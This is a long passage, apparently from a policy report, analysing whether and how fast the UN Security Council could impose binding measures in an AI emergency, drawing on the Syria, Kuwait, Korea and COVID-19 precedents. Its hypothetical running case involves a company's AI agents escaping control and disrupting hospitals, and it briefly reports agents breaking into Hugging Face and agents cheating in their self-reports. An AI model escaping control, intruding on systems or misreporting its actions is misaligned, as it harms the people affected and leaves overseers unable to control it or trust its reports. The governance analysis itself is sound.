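The Council acted faster on Syria's chemical weapons. A sarin attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013 killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September American and Russian diplomats agreed on a plan to remove the weapons. The Council made it binding on 27 September in Resolution 2118, which required Syria to give up its chemical weapons and allow inspectors "immediate and unfettered access". The resolution does not state that the Council was acting under Chapter VII, but it bound Syria because it finds a threat to the peace, uses the word "decides" and recalls the duty to comply under Article 25.

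The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the existing inspectorate for a treaty in force since 1997, went into Syria with UN support. Within about five weeks, Syria had put its declared production equipment out of use. By June 2014, ships had removed the last of Syria's roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, and foreign governments and companies destroyed most of them abroad.

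But Syria had not declared everything. International investigators concluded that the government used sarin again in April 2017, at Khan Shaykhun. In Resolution 2118, the Council had promised to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria failed to comply, but it never did, because that required a new vote and Russia used its veto. The strongest formal penalty came from the OPCW, which suspended some of Syria's rights as a member (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

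Resolution 2118 worked best where Syria declared its weapons, two rival powers had agreed on a plan, and a technical agency was ready to start work. The UN has no such agency for AI, and its scientific panel has no inspectors, laboratories or right of entry. Wasil and colleagues point out that even the IAEA can only report what it finds to governments and the Council. But the IAEA can send people who know what to look for.

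The Council created UNSCOM from nothing, so it could create an AI team too. In an emergency, its members would have to come from governments' AI safety institutes and cybersecurity agencies, and from AI companies, probably including the one whose agents had escaped. Governments would trust the team more easily if they had agreed in advance who would serve on it and what secrets it could see.

### A resolution for the running case

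A drafter could combine these models in one resolution. In the preamble, the Council would determine that the extent of the disruption is a threat to international peace and security, and state that it is acting under Articles 40 and 41. Naming those articles would make section 5 of the American law apply and, as with Southern Rhodesia, reassure members that nobody could treat the text as authorising force.

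| Paragraph | Content in plain words | Binding? | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States must make the company stop running and releasing the model behind the agents, and keep all its records | Yes | US government, then the company |
| 2 | The United States must make the company share what others need to detect and remove the agents, under rules of secrecy | Yes | US government, then the company |
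| 3 | All states must have listed machines on their territory disconnected, without erasing the evidence | Yes | All governments, then data centres and network operators |
| 4 | All states must stop anyone from supplying the agents with computing power or money | Yes | All governments, then cloud providers and banks |
| 5 | Paragraphs 3 and 4 do not apply to connections that hospitals, emergency services and repair teams need | Yes, as a limit on those duties | All governments |
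| 6 | States with listed machines must let a UN technical team check them | Yes | The governments concerned, then the machines' owners |
| 7 | The Secretary-General should assemble the team and a channel for appeals from owners | No duty for states | UN Secretariat |
| 8 | States and companies with the right skills should lend engineers and equipment | No | Whoever is willing |
| 9 | All states must report on what they have done within three days, and weekly after that | Yes | All governments |
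| 10 | Compliance is no admission of fault, and any use of force would need a new decision | A safeguard, with no action required | Nobody |
| 11 | The duties end after 60 days unless the Council renews them | Yes, as a time limit | The Council |

The list of machines would have to change daily and stay confidential, in case the agents could read it, so it could not be part of a public resolution. The Council usually gives such lists to a committee of its own members. The 1540 committee takes all its decisions unanimously, and under that rule a single member could keep a data centre off the list. The drafters could avoid this by letting the technical team add machines at once, which would then stay on the list unless the whole committee voted to remove them.

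Some governments would be willing to comply but unable to. They might not know which machines on their territory were running the agents, or have anybody who could isolate them safely. Britain once told the Council that sanctions are a chain "only as strong as its weakest link", and this is even more true of measures against software that can copy itself. Article 49 of the Charter requires UN members to help one another carry out Council measures, which gives paragraph 8 some legal support, although that paragraph orders nothing. If the disconnections caused a country special economic problems, it could consult the Council about them under Article 50.

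If no permanent member vetoed the text, paragraph 6 would probably be the hardest part to carry out, because data centres hold trade secrets and sometimes military ones. On the day Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540, it announced that it would not accept "any demand for access, much less inspections" of its nuclear facilities. The United States and China could likewise refuse to let foreign engineers into their data centres. A workable compromise might be for each government's own engineers to disconnect and clean the machines while the UN team watched and later tested a sample.

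## Would the permanent members let a resolution pass?

A resolution for the running case would need nine votes and no veto. The nine votes would probably be easier to get, since many Council members would have hospitals and banks in trouble. But the United States and China can each veto the resolution, and they would have to do the most under it.

### Where frontier AI is developed

As of late 2026, the companies with the most capable AI models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot come next. The Center on International Cooperation calls the United States and China "the two AI superpowers", and no company in any other country has caught up with their leading developers.

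The other three permanent members have less at stake as producers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, but its parent company is American. France has Mistral, a smaller developer. Both countries rely heavily on American models, chips and cloud services, so an order shutting down a major American system could disrupt their economies. Russian companies build AI models, but not at the frontier.

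Private investors pay for most American AI development, but the US government is an important customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The same year, China set up a state-backed AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). Both governments therefore have a direct interest in how well their countries' AI companies perform.

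The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. Its binding measures have nearly always targeted states and armed groups with no veto, but an order about frontier AI would very likely affect a company in the United States or China.

### Why a permanent member might say no

Under the draft resolution for the running case, the US company would have to stop running and releasing its model for 60 days, while its competitors, including those in China, could continue. The US government would take that competitive disadvantage seriously. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said in June 2026 that if the United States and its partners set their private sectors free, "no state-directed rival can keep pace", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

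The 60-day limit should make the order easier for the United States to accept, because it could veto any extension. Measures without an end date are riskier for the state they affect. The Council's 1990 embargo on Iraq was to last until the Council voted to lift it, so a single permanent member could keep it in force by vetoing its removal.

Both countries would also worry about exposing secrets to foreign engineers. China would have particular reason to distrust a UN team that included Americans, because US officials acknowledged in January 1999 that American intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq, as cover for spying.

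The company and the US government might also fear claims for compensation. A resolution that traced the disruption to an American company's agents would help any hospital or bank that wanted to sue, and any government that accused the United States of failing to supervise the company. The draft's statement that compliance is no admission of fault would reduce this problem, although a court could still consider the facts for itself.

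US officials have objected most openly to a lasting role for the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. The fear has some basis, since the Council's Resolution 1540 committee has continued long past its original two-year mandate.

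A permanent member with such worries may never have to cast its veto, because the threat of one is often enough to stop a resolution, as Trahan (2022) observes in *Vetoes and the UN Charter*. Sponsors who expect a veto usually weaken their text or withdraw it, so the number of vetoes cast understates their effect. In the running case, American diplomats could object privately to the order to the company, and the sponsors might drop it before most UN members had seen a draft.

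### Why the duty to abstain does not help

The United States could vote on an order to an American company, because the duty to abstain in Article 27(3) does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the draft for the running case falls. Security Council Report points out that the duty also applies only if the member is a party to a dispute, and the running case might not meet that condition either. If an accident has harmed several countries and their governments all want it to end, they have a common problem but not necessarily a dispute. A dispute would arise if, say, China blamed the United States and demanded compensation.

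Even under Chapter VI, members have largely stopped observing the rule. Security Council Report found that only six members had ever abstained because of it, most recently Argentina in June 1960, over Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft that would have declared a referendum in Crimea invalid and urged the parties to settle their dispute through dialogue. That wording placed the draft within Chapter VI, but Sievers and Daws report in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* that no Council member said Russia had to abstain.

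Some lawyers want to revive the duty to abstain. In *The Role of the UN Security Council & General Assembly*, Trahan (2023) suggests that states invoke it more often over Ukraine. In *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, Kato (2025) offers an interpretation meant to restore it. But Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008) calls the rule "essentially worthless" because Chapter VI mostly allows the Council to call on parties to settle their differences.

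That goes slightly too far for an AI emergency, because the Council can also investigate under Chapter VI. If a small state accused the United States of failing to control an AI company, reviving the rule could stop the United States from vetoing an inquiry. The investigators would still need American cooperation to see the company's records, and the Council could not compel that cooperation without Chapter VII.

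### Two drafts that Russia vetoed

Russia has vetoed two recent draft resolutions on newer kinds of threat. Neither would have imposed sanctions or authorised force, and both had wide support.

The first, on climate and security, came to a vote on 13 December 2021. Ireland and Niger had written it, and 113 states backed it. The text, which the UN Security Council (2021) published as a draft, asked the Secretary-General to make climate risk "a central component" of the UN's conflict prevention strategies and to report on the subject within two years. It encouraged governments to consider climate risks but ordered them to do nothing. Twelve members voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. (The UN's press release says that the Council was acting under Chapter VII, but the draft does not mention it.)

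Russia's ambassador gave his reasons in *Explanation of vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia before the vote*. He objected to a "generic automatic link" between climate change and international security, and said the causes of instability differ from country to country. He argued that because climate problems affect the whole world, the resolution would allow "virtually any state" to be put on the Council's agenda. He also doubted that peacekeepers could judge the effects of climate change after a few training courses, and wanted the subject left to scientists and the UN's climate treaty.

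India had a different complaint. Its ambassador said the draft would give responsibility to a body that neither works by consensus nor reflects developing countries' interests, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*. Kenya voted for the draft but did not co-sponsor it, because it saw serious risks in adopting it without broad agreement.

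China had formally objected to a vote, along with Russia and India, but then chose not to use its veto. Crisis Group, an organisation that studies how to prevent wars, reports that other Council members had warned China that voting no could damage its image as a leader in climate diplomacy. Such warnings can evidently affect a permanent member's vote, though they did not change Russia's.

The second draft concerned weapons in outer space. In February 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. The United States and Japan then proposed a resolution that reaffirmed the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction for placement in orbit. The treaty, to which Russia had been a party for more than half a century, already banned such weapons from orbit.

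The sponsors circulated a first draft on 14 March and revised it several times. China and Russia objected to the fourth version and then proposed an amendment calling for measures against all weapons in space, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024). On 24 April the amendment received seven votes for and seven against, two short of the nine it needed. The unamended draft then received 13 votes in favour, but Russia vetoed it and China abstained.

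According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024), Russia's representative, Nebenzia, said that the ban already existed and that the sponsors had singled out weapons of mass destruction to hide their lack of interest in banning other space weapons. He compared this to putting a roof on a house before building the walls. China supported the draft's references to the treaty but wanted the draft to cover more, and preferred to leave such work to specialised bodies such as the Conference on Disarmament.

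American officials suspected another motive. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said that Russia would not have vetoed the text if it had no intention of putting nuclear weapons in space, as Kuramitsu (2024) reports in *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*. The veto increased suspicion of Russia but did not prove Sullivan right, since Russia could have voted no simply to deny Washington a diplomatic victory. A government that refuses an investigation of its own AI company should expect similar suspicion.

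Sponsors of an AI resolution could avoid some of these objections by keeping the text narrow. Nearly every country uses AI, so Russia could repeat that a general text would put "virtually any state" on the agenda. That objection would be harder to make against orders that covered only listed machines for 60 days. A demand to widen the text would be more difficult to handle. Russia or China could agree that the agents must be stopped but insist on adding military AI or US restrictions on chip sales. If the sponsors refused, the government that vetoed the draft could claim it had wanted a stronger one.

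Both vetoed drafts dealt with dangers that might grow over years, so Russia could block them without immediate harm to its own people. That might not be true in an AI emergency.

### When the five have agreed

The permanent members still agree on many issues, including binding measures. They voted for Resolution 1373 on terrorism and Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction, and they all co-sponsored the Ebola resolution.

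Piracy off Somalia may be the most encouraging example. By 2008, pirates were seizing ships from many countries, and the Somali government could not stop them. That June the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1816, which let states cooperating with the government enter Somali waters and use "all necessary means" against piracy. All five permanent members later sent warships to the region. To reassure governments that feared a precedent, the Council stated that the authorisation applied only to Somalia and did not create customary international law. A similar statement in an AI resolution would partly address the American objection to a lasting UN role.

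No government has much reason to protect an uncontrolled AI system, just as none had much reason to protect the pirates. In recent decades permanent members have mostly used the veto to shield themselves or their allies. Many American vetoes have concerned Israel, and Russia has repeatedly vetoed draft resolutions on Syria and Ukraine. AI agents that disabled hospitals in several countries would not be allied with any government, and a government that let them keep running would put its own hospitals at risk.

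In the running case, the United States would even have a reason to propose the resolution, because a binding resolution would oblige China and the other affected countries to disconnect computers that the United States cannot reach. The United States would lose little, since the resolution would require it to do at home what it already planned to do.

The United States and China also began planning for AI incidents in 2026. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that, after a summit in Washington that September, they announced a communication mechanism for such incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. If the two governments agreed on what each would do in an incident, the Council could make their agreement binding on all UN member states. It did something similar in 2013, when it turned an American-Russian plan for Syria's chemical weapons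 into Resolution 2118. The two governments might also decide that they did not need the Council.

This optimism has limits. The pirates came from a country without a veto, whose government had asked for help, and no permanent member had to open its own facilities to stop them. Agreement about an outside danger can also break down. The Council adopted sanctions on North Korea unanimously from 2006 to 2017, but China and Russia vetoed new ones in May 2022, even though North Korea's missile programme had advanced. Even a danger to everyone does not guarantee quick agreement, as the dispute between the United States and China over COVID-19 showed in 2020.

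The United States might veto a resolution even if no other member opposed it. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that American AI development speed up without government ground rules. But the United States has often vetoed drafts on Gaza that all 14 other members supported, so it is used to opposing the rest of the Council on issues it considers important.

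### How the answer changes with origin and harm

The chances of a resolution passing depend heavily on where the system comes from and whose people it harms. The table below covers six versions of the emergency. Most have no close precedent, so the last column is a judgement based on the interests involved.

| Origin of the AI system | Who is harmed | Likeliest objection | Chance of a binding resolution |
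|---|---|---|---|
| US company | Many countries, including the United States and China (the running case) | United States, over orders to the company; China, over access to its data centres | Fair, if the text treats both alike |
| US company | One small state | United States, which may prefer to help directly | Poor |
| US company | China alone | United States, if China seeks blame or compensation | Poor |
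| Chinese company | Many countries, including the United States and China | China, over orders to the company; United States, over access to its data centres | Fair, on the same condition |
| Company in a state without a veto | Many countries, including all five permanent members | None, unless a permanent member protects the host state | Good |
| Unknown | All five permanent members | Any member that fears the trail leads to its own territory | Fair for disconnecting machines, poor for an investigation |

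The Council's record is best when the danger comes from a state without a veto, but few frontier AI systems come from such states. An emergency could still start in one, for example if a company in a smaller country lost control of agents built on a model it had downloaded.

In the running case, the United States and China would each want the other to be bound. American diplomats might ask to remove the paragraph ordering the United States to stop the company. China would then have little reason to accept an order to disconnect computers on its own territory. The drafters could avoid this problem by requiring all states to prevent anyone under their authority from running the model. This would bind the United States without naming it and also cover any copies in China.

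Access to data centres is harder to resolve by changing the resolution's wording, and the sponsors might have to accept voluntary visits and reports from each government. A resolution could pass on those terms, but other countries would then have to trust the United States and China to report truthfully whether they had removed the agents.

Russia, France and the United Kingdom would matter less. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since December 1989, and both want stronger international action on AI safety. Russia has no frontier AI company to protect, and the emergency might be disrupting its hospitals too. But Russia could still threaten a veto to get something unrelated, such as relief from Western sanctions.

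The most dangerous case is probably one in which American AI agents harm only China, because Chinese officials might suspect an attack. In that case, the United States would have the strongest reason to deny fault and face the least domestic pressure to accept international measures. The Council might pass a short resolution asking both governments to share evidence and avoid retaliation, but it probably would not pass a binding order to the company behind the agents.

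### Attempts to restrain the veto

Abolishing the veto would require amending the UN Charter, and all five permanent members must ratify any amendment. Reformers have therefore asked those members to limit their use of the veto voluntarily.

France first proposed in 2013 that the permanent members give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Under its original plan, at least 50 UN members could ask the Secretary-General to determine whether such crimes were taking place. If they were, the permanent members would not use the veto unless their vital national interests were at stake. France and Mexico turned the idea into a political declaration in 2015, and more than 100 states have supported it.

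A group of smaller states launched a separate code of conduct that October. Signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The code applies to elected members as well as permanent ones. More than 120 states have signed it, including France and the United Kingdom. China, Russia and the United States have neither signed the code nor supported the French-Mexican declaration.

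Neither initiative would cover the running case. Genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes are things that people do, and genocide also requires an intent to destroy a group. An accident with AI agents that nobody is directing fits none of these categories, however many patients it harms. The initiatives might become relevant if governments retaliated against one another and a war followed, but by then it would be too late to contain the agents early.

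Trahan's 2022 legal argument faces a similar difficulty. She argues that permanent members must use the veto in line with the Charter's Purposes and Principles, and focuses on vetoes of resolutions about atrocity crimes. A government could try to extend this to AI, because preventing threats to the peace is one of the Charter's purposes. But the United States could reply that a particular order was unnecessary or harmful, and the argument would offer no quick way to overrule it.

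Governments could write a new pledge that permanent members would not veto temporary measures to contain an AI system that nobody controls. They would first have to agree on who would confirm the loss of control. The pledge would add little if the permanent members kept that decision for themselves. If they gave it to somebody else, the United States would probably see that as the kind of international authority it rejects. An exception for vital national interests, as in the French plan, would exclude most cases involving a major AI company from the pledge.

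Informal promises have not been very reliable either. In September 2022, President Biden said that Council members, including the United States, should use the veto only in rare and extraordinary situations. From October 2023, his administration vetoed several draft resolutions on the war in Gaza.

General Assembly Resolution 76/262 is the only one of these initiatives that would certainly apply. Liechtenstein proposed it, France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the co-sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus in April 2022. After any veto, whatever its subject, the Assembly's president must call a debate within ten working days, unless the Assembly is already meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. The resolution also invites the Council to send the Assembly a special report on the veto, and gives the country that cast it priority on the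 list of speakers.

The Assembly used this procedure on 6 May 2024, 12 days after Russia vetoed a draft resolution on space weapons. The Assembly's president expressed concern that the Council had failed to agree on weapons of mass destruction in space (UN Geneva, 2024). Germany's ambassador said her country "deeply regrets" the veto (Leendertse, *National Statement of Germany, delivered during the General Assembly debate*, 2024). Russia did not withdraw its objection. Two weeks later, Russia's own draft on space weapons failed in the Council with only seven votes.

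A debate of this kind might have more influence in an AI emergency, since a government that cast a veto would have to explain itself to countries whose hospitals were still closed. That prospect might persuade it to abstain, much as concern for its image seems to have influenced China in 2021. However, the Assembly could wait up to two weeks after a veto before debating it, and the debate would not reverse the veto.

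## How quickly could the Council act, and on whose evidence?

Even a resolution that avoids a veto can come too late. Agreement among the Council's members affects its speed far more than procedure does. The Stimson Center observes that many UN processes date from "an era of telegrams" and now face dangers that emerge "at the speed of algorithms". But in June 1950, when diplomats were using telegrams, the Council took about a day to respond to the invasion of South Korea. In 2020, with video calls, it took almost four months to adopt a resolution on COVID-19.

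### From alarm to vote

The United Nations' *Chapter I* allows the Council's president to call a meeting at any time and requires one if any Council member asks. The president must also call a meeting when a UN member or the Secretary-General brings a matter before the Council, so in the running case any affected government could ask for one, even without a seat on the Council.

By convention, the Council meets promptly when a request is marked "urgent". Members can still contest the agenda, but this is a procedural question, so adopting it takes nine votes and no member has a veto. In March 2024, Russia wanted to discuss NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. France called for a vote on the agenda, which only six members supported, and the meeting ended. If an AI emergency had closed hospitals, the affected governments would have little trouble getting nine votes.

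Any member can write the draft resolution. On familiar subjects, one member, known as the "penholder", usually writes it. In a new kind of emergency, the government that asked for the meeting would probably write the first version and show it to some or all of the permanent members before the others. Diplomats then negotiate the wording and send each version to their capitals for instructions. When the penholder thinks the text is ready, it puts the draft "under silence", which gives members a deadline for objections. Any member that objects in time "breaks silence" and reopens the talks. The final version goes "in blue", meaning it is ready for a vote. If members agree, they can shorten or skip most of these steps.

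Instructions from capitals are harder to speed up. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of New York, so New York's working day falls mostly during Beijing's night. Egypt and India took no part in a vote on Korea on 27 June 1950 because their representatives had no instructions, and Yemen's ambassador did not vote for the same reason when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The other members went ahead without them. Members would probably wait for a permanent member, since a hurried vote might provoke a veto. In the running case, American diplomats might need answers from several departments and from the company before they could accept an order to stop its model. Diplomats might also distrust the networks that carried their instructions.

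### How long the Council has taken

The table gives dates in New York time. For wars and attacks, the delay runs from the event. For Ebola, it runs from WHO's emergency declaration, and for COVID-19, from the day WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic.

| Emergency | Start | What the Council adopted | Delay | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 24 June 1950 | Resolution 82, 25 June: call for a ceasefire and withdrawal | 1 day | 9–0, 1 abstention |
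| Korea | 24 June 1950 | Resolution 83, 27 June: recommendation to help repel the attack | 3 days | 7–1, 2 not voting |
| Kuwait | 1 August 1990 | Resolution 660, 2 August: demand for Iraq's withdrawal | About 12 hours | 14–0, 1 not voting |
| Kuwait | 1 August 1990 | Resolution 661, 6 August: sanctions | 5 days | 13–0, 2 abstentions |
| Kuwait | 1 August 1990 | Resolution 678, 29 November: authorisation of force | 120 days | 12–2, 1 abstention |
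| Attacks on the United States | 11 September 2001 | Resolution 1368, 12 September: condemnation and a call to cooperate | 1 day | 15–0 |
| Attacks on the United States | 11 September 2001 | Resolution 1373, 28 September: binding duties on terrorist financing | 17 days | 15–0 |
| Ebola | 8 August 2014 | Resolution 2177, 18 September: appeals for help and open borders | 41 days | 15–0 |
| COVID-19 | 11 March 2020 | Resolution 2532, 1 July: demand for a ceasefire | 112 days | 15–0 |

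The fastest cases show that the Council's rules do little to slow it down. The UN Security Council's *473rd Meeting* (1950) records that an American diplomat read Washington's request to the Secretary-General over the telephone at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and the Council met at 2 p.m. the same day. In 1990 Iraqi troops entered Kuwait at about 6.30 p.m. New York time. The Council's meeting was set for 4.45 the next morning, according to its *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Thirty-Second Meeting* (1990), and by then nine members had a draft resolution ready. On 11 September 2001 members issued a press statement within hours of the attacks. They adopted a resolution the next day at a 42-minute meeting, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns, ‘in Strongest Terms’, Terrorist Attacks on United States* (2001).

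These first texts required fairly little of most governments. Resolution 1368 condemned the attacks and expressed the Council's readiness to act, while the binding duties came 16 days later. After the invasion of Kuwait, the Council took five days to adopt *Resolution 661 (1990)*, with all five permanent members in favour. The resolution imposed a trade embargo, with exceptions for medicine and some food, and set up a committee to monitor it. Those five days are probably the best measure of how quickly the Council could impose detailed duties on every state.

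The Council acted even faster on Korea, but only because the Soviet Union was absent. The Soviets had been boycotting the Council since January over who should occupy China's seat, so they could not veto *Resolution 82 (1950)* or the recommendation of military help two days later. That recommendation passed with exactly the seven votes then required. No permanent member is likely to repeat the mistake of staying away.

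The longer delays had different causes. Some of the 120 days before the Council authorised force against Iraq were deliberate, since the United States was still moving troops to the Gulf and members wanted to give sanctions and diplomacy a chance. Even then, the Council gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to withdraw. In the Ebola case, members were slow to treat the epidemic as a matter for the Council, and 38 of the 41 days passed before the United States circulated a draft. COVID-19 is the clearest case of disagreement causing delay, because a Council text was proposed within a week of WHO's announcement.

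### COVID-19 and the argument about WHO

WHO had declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Counted from that declaration, as the Ebola delay was, the Council's delay was 153 days instead of 112. On 18 March Estonia, then an elected member, proposed a press statement. China and South Africa questioned whether the pandemic was linked to international peace and security. Five days later Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a ceasefire in every war, so that aid workers could reach the sick.

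Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020) describes the two sets of talks that followed. The permanent members discussed a French proposal to support the ceasefire, but they stalled because the United States wanted the text to link the virus explicitly to China. The ten elected members worked on a Tunisian draft. South Africa wanted it to encourage easing sanctions that hampered the response, but European members thought the United States would never accept this. Tunisia had hoped to include medical training and vaccine development, but most diplomats wanted to keep to security, and one European official warned against the Council biting off "more than it can chew", as Crisis Group reports.

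France and Tunisia merged their drafts and presented the result on 23 April. By then France had persuaded China and the United States to call the virus COVID-19, and had satisfied Russia and the United States by exempting counter-terrorism operations from the ceasefire. The main remaining dispute was whether to mention WHO. President Trump had announced on 14 April that the United States would stop funding the agency while reviewing its handling of the outbreak. American diplomats then refused any reference to WHO, while China insisted on one. The Council had mentioned the agency in its resolutions on HIV/AIDS and Ebola.

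In early May the sponsors thought they could solve the problem by referring to "specialized health agencies" without naming WHO. They put the draft under silence procedure on 7 May, and the United States objected. Estonia and Germany suggested a shorter text about the ceasefire alone, without success. The United States and China eventually both accepted an even less direct reference, in which the Council would record that it had "considered" a General Assembly resolution of 2 April acknowledging WHO's crucial role. On 28 June the draft went into blue, the final form before a vote. Russia then complained about a late change to the wording on sanctions but proposed no amendment. Members voted in writing because they were not meeting in person, and the resolution was adopted unanimously on 1 July.

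By the time the Council adopted Resolution 2532, the coronavirus had infected 11 million people and killed more than 500,000, according to Reinl's *On coronavirus or conflict, UN struggles to remain relevant*. The resolution demanded an immediate end to fighting in all the conflicts on the Council's agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. Tunisia's ambassador called it a "historic achievement", but experts quoted by Philstar (2020) doubted that it would have any effect and thought the long paralysis had damaged the Council's credibility. Some chances to stop fighting had already passed. The ELN, a Colombian guerrilla group, had observed a ceasefire in April and then ended it. A week after the resolution, it offered another, but Colombia's president refused.

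The Council also used weaker language than it had for Ebola. It said the "unprecedented extent" of the pandemic was "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security", wording that comes from Chapter VI rather than Article 39. Some lawyers see the phrase as a concession made to reach consensus, others as a deliberate choice of prevention over compulsion. Security Council Report's *December 2021 Monthly Forecast* (2021) notes that the Council used it again in Resolution 2565 in 2021. COVID-19 had infected several hundred times as many people as the Ebola epidemic, so the size of a disaster does not determine how the Council classifies it.

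Most of the obstacles from 2020 would reappear in the running case. China might want the resolution to describe the agents as American, much as the United States wanted to link the virus to China. One government might demand "transparency" from the other. Both could accept the main purpose of the text and still spend weeks on a clause about who was to blame or which experts to trust. The sponsors could save time by leaving out the agents' origin, since the Council does not need to specify it to require states to disconnect them.

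### Against the pace of an AI incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted five days. By the company's timeline, which Stanciuc cites, the agents averaged nearly 150 actions an hour. The Council held its meeting on the subject 72 days after the incident ended, but that delay is weak evidence of how fast it could have acted, because nobody had asked it for emergency measures. In 1990, the Council took about five days to impose sanctions on Iraq. Even at that speed, it would have adopted its first detailed orders as the incident was ending.

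Governments would then need time to carry out the Council's resolutions. In 1994 the United States took nine days to turn the Council's arms embargo on Rwanda into an executive order. At those speeds, a binding AI resolution would take about two weeks to reach companies, unless governments prepared their domestic orders while diplomats were still negotiating. Many governments would probably isolate infected machines as soon as they found them, without waiting for the Council.

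People don't need the Council for an incident they can stop in five days. An emergency like the running case could last for weeks or months, so Council orders that arrived after two weeks could still help find the remaining copies and keep them from spreading again.

The harm from the delay would depend on how fast the agents spread, and a delay that was tolerable in an epidemic might not be tolerable here. At the three-week doubling time that United Nations officials reported in 2014, Ebola cases would grow nearly fourfold over the 41 days the Council took. If the agents doubled their number of machines every day, they would have 32 times as many after five days. Nobody knows whether a real system could spread that fast, and the supply of suitable computers would eventually slow it.

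The Council could partly solve this by acting in two steps, as it did over Kuwait. In Resolution 660, which was only a few lines long, it found a breach of the peace, demanded withdrawal under Article 40 and agreed to meet again about further steps. Within a day of an alarm about AI, the Council could find a threat to the peace and require states to isolate machines they already knew about and preserve the evidence. The harder questions of inspections, company secrets and appeals could wait for a second resolution. A short text would also give members less to disagree about, but Estonia and Germany's shorter draft failed in 2020, so brevity alone may not be enough.

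### Who would establish the facts

Members can act within a day only if they believe they know what has happened. Kuwait's ambassador told the Council in 1990 that members must already know the details from radio and television. On 11 September 2001, many of them were in the UN building and could see the smoke.

The facts about Korea were less obvious, since North Korean radio claimed that the South had attacked first. But the General Assembly already had a commission in Korea, instructed to report anything that might lead to war. When Secretary-General Trygve Lie learned at midnight of the fighting, he cabled the commission, and its reply reached him before the Council met. Much of that reply repeated what the South Korean government had told the commission, so it was not fully independent. In its next report, the commission could draw on its own military observers, who had toured the border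 earlier that month and found the South's army organised for defence.

In an AI emergency, the Secretary-General has no such commission to contact. The company would have the model, its internal tests and the records of what its agents had done, but its lawyers would warn it about every admission. The US government could probably learn more than other governments through its testers and intelligence agencies. Outside evaluators such as METR, which investigated the July break-in, usually need a company's permission to see its records. China would have the affected computers on its territory but might not want to share what it found.

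These sources may disagree even when all are honest. For example, the French foreign minister and METR gave different reasons for the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. That difference would hardly affect a Council vote, but in the running case, a disagreement over whether somebody was directing the agents could determine whether China treated the disruption as an accident or an attack.

### The warning from February 2003

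The Council has heard one government's secret evidence before. On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, spent more than an hour trying to convince it that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. He played recordings of intercepted conversations, showed drawings of mobile biological weapons laboratories and satellite photographs, and told members that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources".

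The central claims were wrong. The story of the mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had lied. American intelligence had barely been able to question him. Powell also said Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, although experts in his own government thought they were for rockets. State Department analysts had marked dozens of claims in an early draft of the speech as weak, and most, but not all, were removed before he spoke.

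Other members could not question the defector or examine the original recordings, but they did have UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. On 14 February the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that activity in one set of Powell's photographs could just as easily have been routine. On 7 March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that his inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for enrichment. These reports strengthened the governments that wanted inspections to continue. The United States and Britain gave up seeking a resolution to authorise force and invaded without one. Independent evidence helped the Council avoid endorsing a false claim but could not stop states that had decided to act alone.

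Such presentations are sometimes right, so members should not dismiss them. On 17 February 2022 Antony Blinken, a later secretary of state, warned the Council that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. He acknowledged that people remembered earlier intelligence that had proved wrong. Russia invaded a week later. Governments that remember Iraq can reject a true warning as well as a false one, and in an AI emergency they could lose the first days by doing so.

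An American official who came to the Council with an AI company's records would face the same suspicion, but some of the evidence would be easier to check than Powell's. If the agents were running in several countries, engineers in each could examine their own machines and compare their findings with the company's account. Hugging Face did this when it reconstructed the July break-in. A small hospital could not do the same, and even skilled engineers might struggle if the agents had altered the records. Investigators also should not take an agent's own description of its actions at face value, given the cheating that Bengio described to the Council.

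### What the UN's scientific panel could supply

The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, is the nearest thing it has to an independent source. Its 40 members serve as individuals and come from many countries, including the United States and China. The General Assembly gave them the job of assessing existing research and publishing an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. They gave their account of the July break-in about two months after it happened. That was soon enough for a debate, but in an emergency the Council would need a first assessment within hours.

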